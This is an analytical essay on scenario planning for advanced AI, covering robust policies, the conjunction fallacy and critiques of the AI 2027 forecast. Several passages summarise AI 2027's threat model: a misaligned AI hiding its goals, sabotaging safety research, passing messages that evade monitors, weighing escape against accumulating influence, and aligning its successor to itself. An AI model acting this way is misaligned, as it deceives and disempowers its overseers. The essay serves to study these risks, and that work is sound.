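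Pavel and colleagues started from an imagined future and asked what would have to be true for it to come about. This reverses the usual method, in which a planner starts from a plan and asks what would make it fail. They make no specific policy recommendations.

### Finding a robust policy

A robust policy does acceptably well across many futures, even if another policy would do better in any one of them. For example, the government of a medium-sized country preparing for advanced AI could build a large national datacentre, wait and buy whatever AI it needs later, or rent computing power from abroad while training inspectors to test AI systems. The following scores, from 0 to 100, are invented, and a score below 30 means the policy has failed.

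| Policy | Slow progress | Cheap, widely shared AI | Fast progress, few owners | Fast progress, unsafe AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a datacentre | 20 | 50 | 95 | 10 |
| Wait and buy later | 90 | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Rent and train inspectors | 65 | 65 | 55 | 50 |

If a few foreign companies own the best AI and restrict access to it, a country with its own datacentre is in an excellent position. But if progress is slow, the datacentre stands half empty, and if AI proves unsafe, the country has spent its budget on running systems it can't control. Waiting saves money if progress is slow, but leaves the country unable to buy access to the best AI if a few companies keep it for themselves.

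A government that was sure of fast progress and few owners should build, and one that was sure of slow progress should wait. Renting isn't the best policy in either case, but it never scores below 50, while building and waiting each fail in two futures. A government that can't tell which future is coming might therefore prefer to rent.

Planners can also measure regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the future that occurs. If the government builds and progress is slow, its regret is 90 − 20 = 70. The largest possible regret is 70 for building, 80 for waiting and 40 for renting, so renting is also the best choice by this measure.

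Planners can improve a policy by looking at where it does worst. Renting has its largest regret in the future where a few companies own the best AI, so the government could also buy land and a power connection for a datacentre, and build only if foreign companies start to restrict access, which would be the signpost. If these preparations lower the score by 5 points in the other three futures but raise it from 55 to 75 in this one, the largest regret falls from 40 to 30.

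Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, make a similar argument for the United States. They say the government should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course that takes, and on keeping its options open afterwards. Their strategy aims neither to win the race to advanced AI nor to slow it down. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a January 2026 meeting at which members of Congress and outside experts discussed "no-regrets" actions, steps that would be worth taking however AI develops. "No-regrets" is a stricter standard than robustness, because a robust policy may leave a government wishing it had done something else.

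### What a planner still has to predict

Scenario planners often argue that this approach works where forecasting doesn't. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, applies this argument to extreme risks from AI, which it says neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods can reliably predict. The Government Office for Science says that more data or calculation can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. The invented table seems to support them, since the government in it could choose to rent without knowing which of the four futures would happen.

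But the result depends on which four futures someone chose. Suppose a fifth is added, in which a war cuts the country off from foreign computing power. Waiting and renting both score 5 there, and building scores 60. The worst score is now 5 for renting and 10 for building, so a government that judges each policy by its worst result should build. If it instead minimizes its largest regret, it should still rent, because the largest regret is 55 for renting and 70 for building. The best policy now depends on which rule the government uses.

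A planner can nearly always think of a future in which a given policy fails. A solar storm could wreck every datacentre, and a government that took this scenario as seriously as one in which AI progress is slow would never build a datacentre. Planners usually leave out the solar storm because they think it's too unlikely to matter, which is a judgement about probability. Even planners who refuse to estimate probabilities make such judgements when they decide which scenarios are plausible.

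Scenario writers also leave out futures for reasons other than how likely they are. The Centre for Future Generations left out a future in which people can freely download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did this "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse was more relevant to policy and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. This makes sense for a set designed to warn people. But if officials use the same set to decide whether to ban such models, the ban will look better than it should, because the set omits the future in which the ban would do the most harm.

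The British office added Augmented Growth in 2026 partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The set therefore includes more than bad outcomes, but the mix of good and bad scenarios doesn't show how likely either kind is, so a policy that works in four scenarios out of five doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of success.

Probabilities matter again when no policy does well in every future. Suppose the government can't rent and has to choose between building and waiting in the original four futures. Waiting has the better worst score, 15 against 10, but building has the smaller maximum regret, 70 against 80. Neither rule uses probabilities explicitly, and judging by the worst score means considering only the future in which each policy does worst, however unlikely. The government should probably build if it thinks there is a 50% chance of fast progress with few owners,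 and probably wait if it thinks the chance is 5%.

Even renting is a kind of insurance, because the country loses 25 points compared with waiting if progress turns out to be slow. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends partly on how likely the other futures are. The case for Frelinger and Mueller's strategy also depends partly on these likelihoods. Someone who is nearly certain that the first country to build AGI will dominate all the others would see not trying to win as a large gamble.

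Planners can defend the method by turning the calculation round. Instead of estimating every probability in advance, the government can ask which probabilities would change its decision. Let p be the probability of fast progress with few owners, and divide the rest equally among the other three original futures. Building then has a higher average score than renting only if

$$95p + \frac{20+50+10}{3}(1-p) > 55p + \frac{65+65+50}{3}(1-p),$$

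which means that p has to be above about 45%. Similarly, waiting beats renting only if slow progress has a probability above about 48%. Ministers may be unable to agree whether the chance of fast progress with few owners is 10% or 35%, but in this example they don't have to. They only have to agree that it's below 45%, and that slow progress is below 48%. This is a much easier judgement than a dated forecast, though it's still a judgement about what will happen.

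Official scenario reports often also contain forecasts. The British office says AI capabilities will continue to increase, and it expects a small number of companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030. But in its Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. The office says its general findings aren't predictions either, but a reader could reasonably conclude that it considers Open Frontier less likely than some of the other scenarios.

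Cass-Beggs and da Mota are more open about this. They say a complete stall in AI progress seems unlikely, and governments should prepare now for AGI or superintelligence within five years, partly because such scenarios are becoming more plausible. The size of the danger also supports their advice, but the advice would be much weaker if they saw almost no chance of AGI by then.

### Exercises on a single scenario

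Defence analysts sometimes work with one future at a time. RAND has been running a series of "Day After AGI" exercises on how the United States should respond to possible AI developments, and has reported on individual scenarios separately. Two of these reports, both titled *Infinite Potential*, cover the exercises on the Robot Insurgency scenario (Vermeer and Predd, 2025) and the Two Moonshots scenario (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025).

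One advantage of using a single scenario in an exercise is that participants have to decide what to do about a particular event, and can't avoid a hard decision by pointing out that things might turn out differently. The *AI 2027* team's tabletop exercises also put players in this position, though the team used them to help write its story.

People given the same story can still disagree about what to do. In the Two Moonshots exercises, Predd and colleagues found that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if this meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

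## What added detail does to probability

Anyone who turns a forecast into a story has to add particulars, and each one either lowers the story's probability or leaves it where it was. This follows from the conjunction rule, which says that two things can't both be true more often than either one is:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B).$$

Suppose that AI automates coding by 2028 in 300 out of 1,000 possible futures. China might steal that AI in some or all of those 300, but both events can't happen in more than 300. Adding a detail to a story therefore makes it less probable, unless the rest of the story already guarantees that detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used this rule to criticise futurists in his blog post *Conjunction Fallacy* (2007). He pointed out that extra detail can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable, and asked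 readers how many details their favourite futurist adds.

The rule also means that a story can't be likelier than its least likely claim. Lifland recalled giving about 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AIs adopt in *AI 2027*, so by his estimate the full story can't have a probability above about 20%. Alexander saw about a 20% chance that events would move faster than in the story. If the AIs' goals don't depend on the speed of progress, multiplying the two figures gives the story a probability of 2% to 4%, before accounting for the Chinese theft or the vote in October.

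How much each detail costs depends on what the story already contains. The chain rule expresses this exactly, with the vertical bar meaning "given that":

$$P(A_1, A_2, \ldots, A_n) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \cdots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \ldots, A_{n-1}).$$

### Ten claims at 80%

Suppose a story makes ten claims and each has an 80% chance of being true when considered by itself. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But if a single cause would make all ten true, and none can be true without it, the chance that all ten are true equals the chance that the cause occurs, which is 80%.

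Most stories fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose the shared cause is 80% likely, and each claim has a 95% chance of being true with it and a 20% chance without it. Each claim is still 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80% likely, but now all ten are true about 48% of the time. Claims can also make each other less likely, so a story could be improbable or even impossible although each of its ten events is likely.

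| How the ten claims are related | Chance that all ten are true |
|---|---|
| At least one always fails | 0% |
| They are independent | 11% |
| A shared cause makes each 95% likely, against 20% without it | 48% |
| A shared cause makes each 98% likely, against 8% without it | 65% |
| A shared cause guarantees all ten, and none happens without it | 80% |

Critics and defenders of a story can misunderstand each other because "80%" could mean two things. If it is the chance of each claim considered by itself, a critic who multiplies the ten figures is wrongly assuming independence. If it is the chance of each claim given that all the earlier ones have come true, the product of 11% is right however closely the claims are connected. Objecting that the events support each other would then count the connection twice.

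### Which claims in AI 2027 hang together

The largest group of connected claims in *AI 2027* is about the speed of AI progress. AI automates coding in March 2027 and the rest of AI research by August, and superintelligence arrives in December. Lifland's argument about takeoff speed implies that these milestones tend to come early together or late together. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander adds that a shortage of chips needn't slow the later steps, because smarter researchers use the available chips more efficiently, and about half of all AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. For a reader who accepts this reasoning and the date for automated coding, adding most of the other technical events of 2027 makes the story only slightly less probable.

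Many of the political events also depend on speed. The White House becomes alarmed because AI keeps surprising it. Lifland said the team assumed companies would keep officials informed because the government might otherwise find out what they had been hiding. The 2028 boom in robot factories also depends on the superintelligence of 2027 to direct it.

Another group of claims depends on people being unable to read the AIs' reasoning, which helps Agent-4 hide its goals and sabotage safety research. The story has AIs think in long lists of numbers, but the AI Futures Project names two other developments that would have a similar effect. Companies might train AIs to reason in an artificial language, or might train them to produce English that looks nice, which could lead them to pass each other messages that monitors don't notice. At least one of the three is more likely to happen than any particular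 one, so the story could be wrong about the lists of numbers without making the rest much less likely.

The plot also relies on the assumption that a single company leads. Agent-4 stays inside OpenBrain instead of trying to escape, and gains influence over the company and then the government. On AXRP, Filan suggested to Lifland that this plan would work less well if three companies were tied, since each company's AI might influence only a third of the government. Lifland thought officials would probably trust one company much more than the others, but he wasn't sure.

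Almost nothing depends on some of the story's other details. In 2026, the stock market rises by 30% and 10,000 people protest in Washington against AI. The committee votes 6–4 but could as easily have voted 7–3. Even the choice of a bioweapon adds little to the argument, since Lifland considers the loss of human control "overdetermined" once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything.

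The Chinese theft of Agent-2 is different from all of these. Fast progress gives China a reason to steal the model, but it doesn't guarantee that Chinese spies succeed, and in the story they would probably get only one chance. A lot then follows from their success. China was well behind before the theft, and in October the committee is reluctant to slow down because China is only two months behind. Readers can judge how fragile the story is by looking for claims like this one, which later events depend on but earlier events don't make certain.

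### Is an almost certainly false story a poor guide?

The argument against detailed stories, set out in full, goes like this:

1. Each added detail lowers the probability that the whole story is true.
2. *AI 2027* has a great many details, so the whole story is almost certainly false.
3. A story that is almost certainly false is a poor guide to the future.

Each detail added to a story lowers its probability, unless the rest of the story already guarantees that detail. If a story contains 100 independent details and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 38,000. *AI 2027* is almost certainly false as a whole, and its authors, who call their task "impossible", wouldn't disagree.

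But a low probability doesn't make the story a poor guide, because every complete description of the future is improbable, including the true one. Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. An exact account of the year 2020, written in 2018, would have seemed absurdly unlikely to its readers.

It is more useful to ask how likely the future is to be close to the story. If a story makes ten independent claims, each 80% likely to be true, there is only an 11% chance that all ten are true, but a 68% chance that at least eight are and an 88% chance that at least seven are. Somebody who had planned around the story would probably find that most of it had happened.

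A common cause affects the chance of getting most claims right less than the chance of getting them all right, and can even lower it. If the ten claims, each 80% likely, are either all true or all false, the chance of getting at least seven right is 80%, compared with 88% if they are independent. The speed of progress has a similar effect in *AI 2027*. If the scenario is right about the speed, it will be right about many things at once, but if it is wrong, readers can't expect its other claims about 2027 to make up for the error.

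Critics can still object that the futures close to the story are improbable too. This is a much better objection, because it is true of some stories and false of others. It may apply to *AI 2027* in at least one respect, since Lifland thinks the team probably included too few wild events. When he helped to publish it, his median for AGI was also about four years later than the date in the story. Whether he expected the future to be close to the story depends on whether AGI in 2031 counts as close.

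### Who decides what counts as close

When Kokotajlo introduced *AI 2027*, he wrote that he hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". An author can nearly always find some resemblance afterwards. Counting the correct claims is stricter, but a claim about the size of a protest then counts as much as one about human extinction, and an author could improve the score by adding dozens of safe predictions.

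Two futures are close enough for a reader's purposes if the same preparations would work well in both. Suppose misaligned AIs take control in 2030, as in *AI 2027*, but don't use a bioweapon. This is nearly the same story for a researcher trying to stop AIs from taking control, but a very different one for a health ministry that stockpiled vaccines after reading the scenario. If AGI arrives in 2031 and everything else happens as written, the researcher has the same problem and more time to solve it, while an investor who borrowed heavily to profit from AGI in 2027 may be bankrupt.

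So no single measure of closeness will suit everyone. But a story can still be judged wrong if somebody chooses the standard before the events happen. The AI Futures Project did this for the AIs' reasoning. It named alternatives to reasoning in lists of numbers that would leave the story much the same, and said that honest reasoning in English would not. Similar notes on every major turn of the plot would make it much harder for the authors or their critics to change the standard later.

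A standard for judging whether a story came close can also be too loose to be useful. If a story counts as close whenever AI improves quickly and governments become worried, then *AI 2027* is close to a wide range of futures, but so are the British government's Take-Off scenario and many stories in which AI remains under control. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out specific hypotheses is valuable even when each one is unlikely. A reader can check for looseness by applying the same standard to rival stories. If they all pass, meeting the standard doesn't show that any one story got something right that the others missed.

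### What writers learn from being specific

Detail also has an advantage, which is that it makes writers choose. Someone who says that "a misaligned AI might escape" doesn't have to decide what the AI does next. *AI 2027* did have to decide, and escaping began to look like a bad plan. The leading companies own most of the world's AI chips, and an AI that took over many of the others would probably be noticed. It would then fall behind the AIs that were still improving inside the companies. Staying put gives the AI access to the companies' chips and, before long, to the people who rely on its advice. Kokotajlo had been arguing this for some time before the story was written, but writing it made the team compare the two plans step by step. Lifland could then name the conditions under which escaping would still make sense, such as when the AI can't pass its goals on to its successor.

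Detail also exposes contradictions. Filan asked why Agent-4 aligns its successor, Agent-5, on the first attempt when humans have found alignment so hard. Lifland replied that Agent-4 is far more capable than human researchers, perhaps puts a thousand times as much thought into the task, and holds back other research to gain time. He also suggested that any advanced AI might drift towards the same broadly useful goals, so Agent-4 would have little to do. Filan pointed out that this wouldn't explain the story, because Agent-4 gives Agent-5 the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, which Agent-5 wouldn't want by default. Lifland agreed. They could settle this quickly only because the story specifies what Agent-5 wants.

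The best example is an ending that the team failed to write. The published slowdown ending depends on a few months being enough to make AI safe, and the authors also wanted an ending that would go well if more time was needed. Lifland said they tried for a while but had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic, because a long slowdown needs geopolitical assumptions that were very hard to make.

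Someone writing in general terms could have avoided this difficulty with a sentence such as "Governments agree to pause until AI is safe." The writer of a dated story has to explain why a country two months behind would stop, how each side would check on the other, and why the agreement would last for years. The team's failure is some evidence that a long slowdown would be hard to achieve. The evidence is limited because only a few people tried, and they started from October 2027, when China already had a stolen model and OpenBrain already depended on a misaligned one. A slowdown that began earlier might face fewer obstacles.

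The same group, AI Futures Project, has since published *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal between the two countries, followed by a cautious decade in which people solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

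This doesn't remove the earlier difficulty. The group calls *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. While the team was writing the scenario, Lifland explained that the US government in it would act as the team hoped. The writers could therefore include a deal they didn't expect to happen, which they hadn't allowed themselves to do in *AI 2027*. On a podcast from Lawfare, which covers law and national security, Kokotajlo discussed why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

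Even so, writing out the recommendation as a story had some of the same benefits. Lifland said it forced the team to think through what all the rules would need to be and what each side would try to do. It also gave readers something specific to criticise. One commenter on the announcement, who admitted to having only skimmed *AI 2040*, argued that limits on giant datacentres might not be enough, because researchers might discover an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the spread of research as well, with American and Chinese officials constantly present in each other's laboratories. This proposal was also specific enough to criticise, and someone else asked what would stop both governments from secretly running such an algorithm once they both knew about it.

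Some kinds of detail attract more useful criticism than others. Lifland was disappointed by the alternative scenarios people submitted after *AI 2027*, and he would have liked more work that built on the story. The criticism that changed his mind was mostly about the timelines forecast, where Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal found problems that led the team to revise its model. A wrong number in a forecast is easier to point out than an unlikely event in a story, because a critic of the story has to show that something else was more likely.

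### Scenario sets are conjunctions too

The conjunction rule applies equally to scenario sets, since each scenario also combines several claims. In the first British edition, a scenario consisted of five outcomes, one for each critical uncertainty. If each uncertainty had two equally likely outcomes, independent of the others, each of the 32 combinations would have a probability of about 3%, and the five that the experts chose would have a combined probability of only 16%.

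The real figure probably differs, because the outcomes aren't independent and the office ruled out 19 combinations as inconsistent. If the remaining 13 were equally likely and included all five scenarios, the set would cover 38% of the probability. The true coverage could be much higher or lower, because the experts weren't trying to choose the most likely combinations.

Adding a claim to a story can only reduce the story's probability, but adding a scenario to a set can only increase the chance that one of them will happen. If no two scenarios in the set can both happen, their probabilities add, so five scenarios with a 6% chance each give a 30% chance that one of them will happen.

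Counting near matches also helps a set of scenarios. Each of the 32 British combinations has five neighbours that differ from it in one outcome, so a single scenario and its neighbours cover 6 of the 32. With five scenarios, some of these groups of six always overlap, so together they cover at most 26. But a planner still has to decide whether a neighbour is close enough. Two futures might differ only in whether AI often evades human control, and for most purposes that is an enormous difference.

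The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) explains in unusual detail how it narrowed its 512 combinations, so readers can see what its choices exclude. It gives four examples of what it removed, two of which it judged implausible: an all-out race without automated AI research, and a future with a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China but no treaty. Ruling out these two leaves 336 combinations.

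The other two examples, which concern relevance, remove another 126. One is the future with freely available models and no mass misuse. The other is any future with neither automated AI research nor a reliable method for aligning very advanced AI, which roughly describes the world in April 2025, when CFG finished collecting material for the project. CFG reasoned that alignment matters less when AI is less capable. It presumably meant to stop treating alignment as a separate question in slow futures, and its Plateau scenario does cover slow progress. It has no similar scenario for the future without mass misuse. These counts aren't probabilities, but they show how large a share of the possible futures a set of scenarios can leave out.

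A set of scenarios can also look more complete than it is. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* arranges its five main scenarios by whether AI research speeds itself up or progress levels off, and by whether one actor dominates or several compete. Almost any future fits somewhere on a grid like that, but the stories cover far fewer futures, because each describes only one of the many ways in which progress could level off or one actor could dominate.

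The same is true of the British Take-Off scenario. Its scores describe a broad class of futures with very capable and poorly controlled AI, and that class might have a substantial probability. The narrative adds particulars, such as a leaked memo about an AI that tried to copy itself. Officials can prepare for the whole class, but if they prepare mainly for events like the memo, they are relying on a single detailed story, as a reader of *AI 2027* might. The other four scenarios in the set don't make that story more likely.

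## Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

The leaked memo in the British Take-Off scenario makes the scenario less probable, but many readers would probably find it more convincing with the memo. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave dozens of problems to more than 3,000 people and found that extra detail often made an event seem likelier. They called it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a combination of events likelier than one of the events in it.

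### The bank teller and the doctors

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

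Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to representativeness, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it fits a mental picture. Linda doesn't resemble a typical bank teller, but she resembles a feminist, so adding feminism improves the fit. When another 88 students ranked the same descriptions by how much Linda resembled them, 85% put the feminist bank teller above the plain bank teller.

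People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which is called availability. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but words ending in "ing" are much easier to think of.

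Expertise did little to prevent the mistake. Doctoral students in decision science, who had taken advanced courses in probability, made it 85% of the time on the Linda problem when the two statements appeared in a list of eight. Practising doctors did no better on medical questions. In one, they ranked the possible symptoms of a woman with a blood clot in her lungs by likelihood. The list included partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such patients, and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, which is typical. Across five problems like this, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the pair as likelier than the unusual symptom alone.

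### The invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that stories about the future would have the same effect, because a story joins an outcome to a possible cause. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about possible events in the following year. Half estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by the earthquake.

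In July 1982 they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspended in the same year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, using geometric means to limit the effect of a few very high answers. The second group gave the more demanding prediction more than three times the probability.

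The effect was smaller when they asked the forecasters about oil. The average estimated probability was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman guessed that a fall in consumption already brings a price rise to mind, so mentioning one adds less. If they are right, a story gains the most plausibility from causes its readers wouldn't have thought of themselves.

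### Other explanations

People might give these answers without making a mistake in reasoning. A student who sees the two statements about Linda side by side might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by rewording the statement to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement. The share of students who rated the feminist bank teller as more probable fell from 82% to 57%. Misreading may therefore explain some of the effect, but most students still made the error.

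Students might also take "probable" to mean roughly "informative". An economist who predicts inflation between 6% and 9% gives a more useful forecast than one who predicts between 3% and 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. To avoid this ambiguity, Tversky and Kahneman had people choose bets. They offered $25 to anyone who picked a sequence of colours that then came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which can only come up if the shorter one does. Among the students who played for real money, 65% still chose the longer sequence, presumably because it had a more typical share of greens.

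The wording of the question can make a large difference. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. 65% gave a higher figure for the second. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. A critic could reasonably conclude that people handle probability much better when they can picture a number of cases.

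The Poland experiment avoids several of these problems. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could compare the two and take "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". The forecasters gave numbers, so they weren't simply choosing the more informative statement, and they knew what a probability was. The second group may have estimated the chance of a diplomatic break if the Soviet Union invaded, instead of the chance that both would happen. But then their answers should have been much higher than half a percent. Tversky and Kahneman think people still estimate the chance of both events, but that the conditional probability pulls their estimates upwards.

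The design also has a weakness, because no individual forecaster contradicted himself. The group that judged only the diplomatic break may not have thought about Poland. If so, the scenario may have reminded the other group of a real danger, and 0.14% may have been the worse estimate. The two averages are inconsistent, but the experiment can't show which was wrong. Tversky and Kahneman themselves wrote that people overestimate events that fit their mental picture, underestimate events that don't, or both. Neither event happened in 1983, but one year is almost no evidence about probabilities this small.

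### Why reasons make a story convincing

Tversky and Kahneman gave 171 students a description of Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, who is under police investigation. Some ranked how likely it was that he had killed one of his employees, and others how likely it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. The students who read the motive ranked the killing higher, even though Mr P. could have killed an employee for many other reasons. The effect seemed to depend on the motive being plausible and explaining the crime, but not being one that people would think of immediately.

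*AI 2027* gives many reasons of this kind. For example, the committee votes to carry on because China is only two months behind. This makes the vote easier to believe, but it is also another claim that could be false.

A single detailed story also hides other ways things could turn out. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose five independent events, such as a war over Taiwan or a shortage of electricity, could each delay AGI by several years, and each has a 15% chance of happening. None would make a very convincing story on its own, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%.

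Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible. They objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities, citing the "illusory insight that they often provide". Their experiments also suggest a partial remedy. In the health survey, people made far fewer errors if they first estimated the share of men over 55. Errors were rarest, at 11%, among people who did this and also answered with numbers of men instead of percentages. Before starting *AI 2027*, a reader could similarly write down in how many of 100 possible futures AI automates coding by March 2027, then check that their number for the whole story is lower.

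### Reading several scenarios

A scenario set gives readers rival stories instead of just one. But if readers judge each story separately, its details and reasons can make it seem likelier, and the probabilities can add up to more than 100%. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, describes experiments in *Expert Political Judgment* in which this happened to experts who divided the future into many scenarios.

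Suppose an official reads the five British scenarios, one a day, and gives them probabilities of 30%, 25%, 35%, 30% and 20%. These add up to 140%, but the total can't exceed 100% if at most one of the scenarios can describe 2030. She also has to leave room for futures that the office didn't write about. If she gives those a 20% chance, the five scenarios have to total 80%, and scaling them down proportionally cuts the 35% one to 20%. She might never notice the problem if she reads only one scenario, or if nobody asks her for numbers.

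There is also evidence that working with scenarios can improve forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament organised by an American intelligence research agency, ran a randomised comparison of scenario training, probability training and no training. According to *Better forecasting*, a set of online course notes, each kind of training took less than an hour a year and improved accuracy by around 10% over four years. The project measured accuracy with Brier scores, where lower is better. The score for each question is the squared gap between the forecaster's stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Somebody who gave 70% to an event that happened scores 0.09. A 10% improvement could mean going from an average of 0.20 to 0.18.

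The scenario training taught people to identify what was driving events, question their assumptions and consider the best and worst cases. It also taught them that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, a rule that Tetlock's experts broke. The trial therefore supports working through several futures while keeping their probabilities consistent. It isn't much evidence about people who read someone else's finished story. Training people to look up how often similar events have happened in the past helped about as much, so the trial doesn't show that scenarios work better.

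The layout of a set can also mislead readers who want a forecast. When five scenarios are ordered by how capable AI becomes, readers may take the middle one as the official expectation. In the British set this would be Augmented Growth, a fairly comfortable future that the office didn't choose for its likelihood. A set with an even number of scenarios has no middle one, but readers can still take whichever looks most like the present as the forecast.

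Equal space can similarly suggest equal probability. If a minister gives each of the five British scenarios a 20% chance, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks in 40% of futures, matches most people at most tasks in 40%, and outperforms experts at virtually everything in 20%. If the office had written a second story about AI that outperforms experts, the same minister would have given each level a one-third chance, though nothing about AI would have changed. Treating RAND's eight scenarios as equally likely would likewise suggest a 25% chance that nobody develops AGI, only because Pavel and colleagues put that outcome in two boxes of their grid.

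### Charts, code and appendices

Some critics of *AI 2027* think its technical material did more than its plot to make it persuasive. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, an article in a foresight newsletter, argues that graphs, equations and appendices created an "illusion of rigor" by making speculation look like science, and that much of the public can't easily tell the two apart. It calls mathematics that lends credibility to speculative claims "mathiness".

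The article relies heavily on titotal's analysis of the timelines model. Titotal complained that the team hadn't justified its assumption that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last, or included any uncertainty about that figure. Titotal also objected that the trend would reach infinity on the same date whether AI today could complete tasks lasting a fraction of a second or an hour, which is hard to accept as a description of progress.

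The team revised its model in response. Lifland told AXRP that he accepted some criticisms of the forecast but rejected basically all of the arguments against making such forecasts, which he considered a separate matter. He also thought titotal's overall framing was too dismissive.

A reader who saw a scenario about 2027 with an appendix forecasting when AI would automate coding would naturally assume that the forecast had produced the date. The team had chosen the year first, so the appendix gave the date more authority than it deserved. But titotal could find the model's faults because the team had published it, and readers might have trusted a story without appendices for its style alone.

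The newsletter overstates parts of its case. It accuses the team of failing to quantify its uncertainty, but cites the team's estimate of a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. It calls the neglect of chips and electricity a glaring omission, although *AI 2027* has an appendix on chip production and lists OpenBrain's power requirements beside the text. The newsletter may still be right that the team's assumptions about supply were too optimistic, but that is a different criticism.

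It also repeats a calculation by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI. Marcus gave each of eight conditions for the *AI 2027* scenario a 5% chance and multiplied them to get about 1 in 26 billion. Multiplying them is a mistake unless each 5% already assumes that the earlier conditions have come true. If the first has a 5% chance and each of the other seven is 80% likely given the ones before, the result is about 1%. Splitting a future into many doubtful conditions can therefore make it seem far too unlikely. Marcus's numbers are also no better supported than the team's 10%, and his result depends on them just as heavily.

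### Readers who fixed on 2027

The title had a stronger effect than the team expected. Lifland said it was one reason many people focused on when AGI would arrive. Some fixed on exactly 2027, and others were annoyed to learn that the year wasn't the team's median estimate. He still thought the overall effect was good, because many readers came to accept that AGI could arrive soon, roughly as the team had intended.

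Even careful labels didn't always prevent misunderstanding. The team's website originally showed forecasts based on Lifland's estimates, with his name beside the graphs, but journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo because he was better known. The team later switched to showing Kokotajlo's figures to avoid the confusion.

A single date is easier to remember than a distribution over many years. Most people may also be poor at adjusting probabilities for time. *Better forecasting* notes that ordinary forecasters gave roughly the same probability whether an event had six months or twelve months to happen, while the best forecasters noticed the difference. Someone who finishes *AI 2027* thinking that AGI is "about 50% likely" may not have asked whether this means by the end of 2027 or by 2035. For Lifland, whose median was around 2031 when the story came out, the probabilities for those two dates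 were very different.

### Experiments on warnings about AI

No published experiment seems to have tested how reading *AI 2027* changes people's beliefs, or whether one story affects them differently from a set of scenarios. Several recent studies tested other kinds of warnings about AI.

The closest study is Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. One was a vivid passage from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of how AI might develop in the near future. Another was a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. The experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the readings. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each reading, so the study could easily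 have missed a moderate effect. One expert complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which suggests that drama can also put people off.

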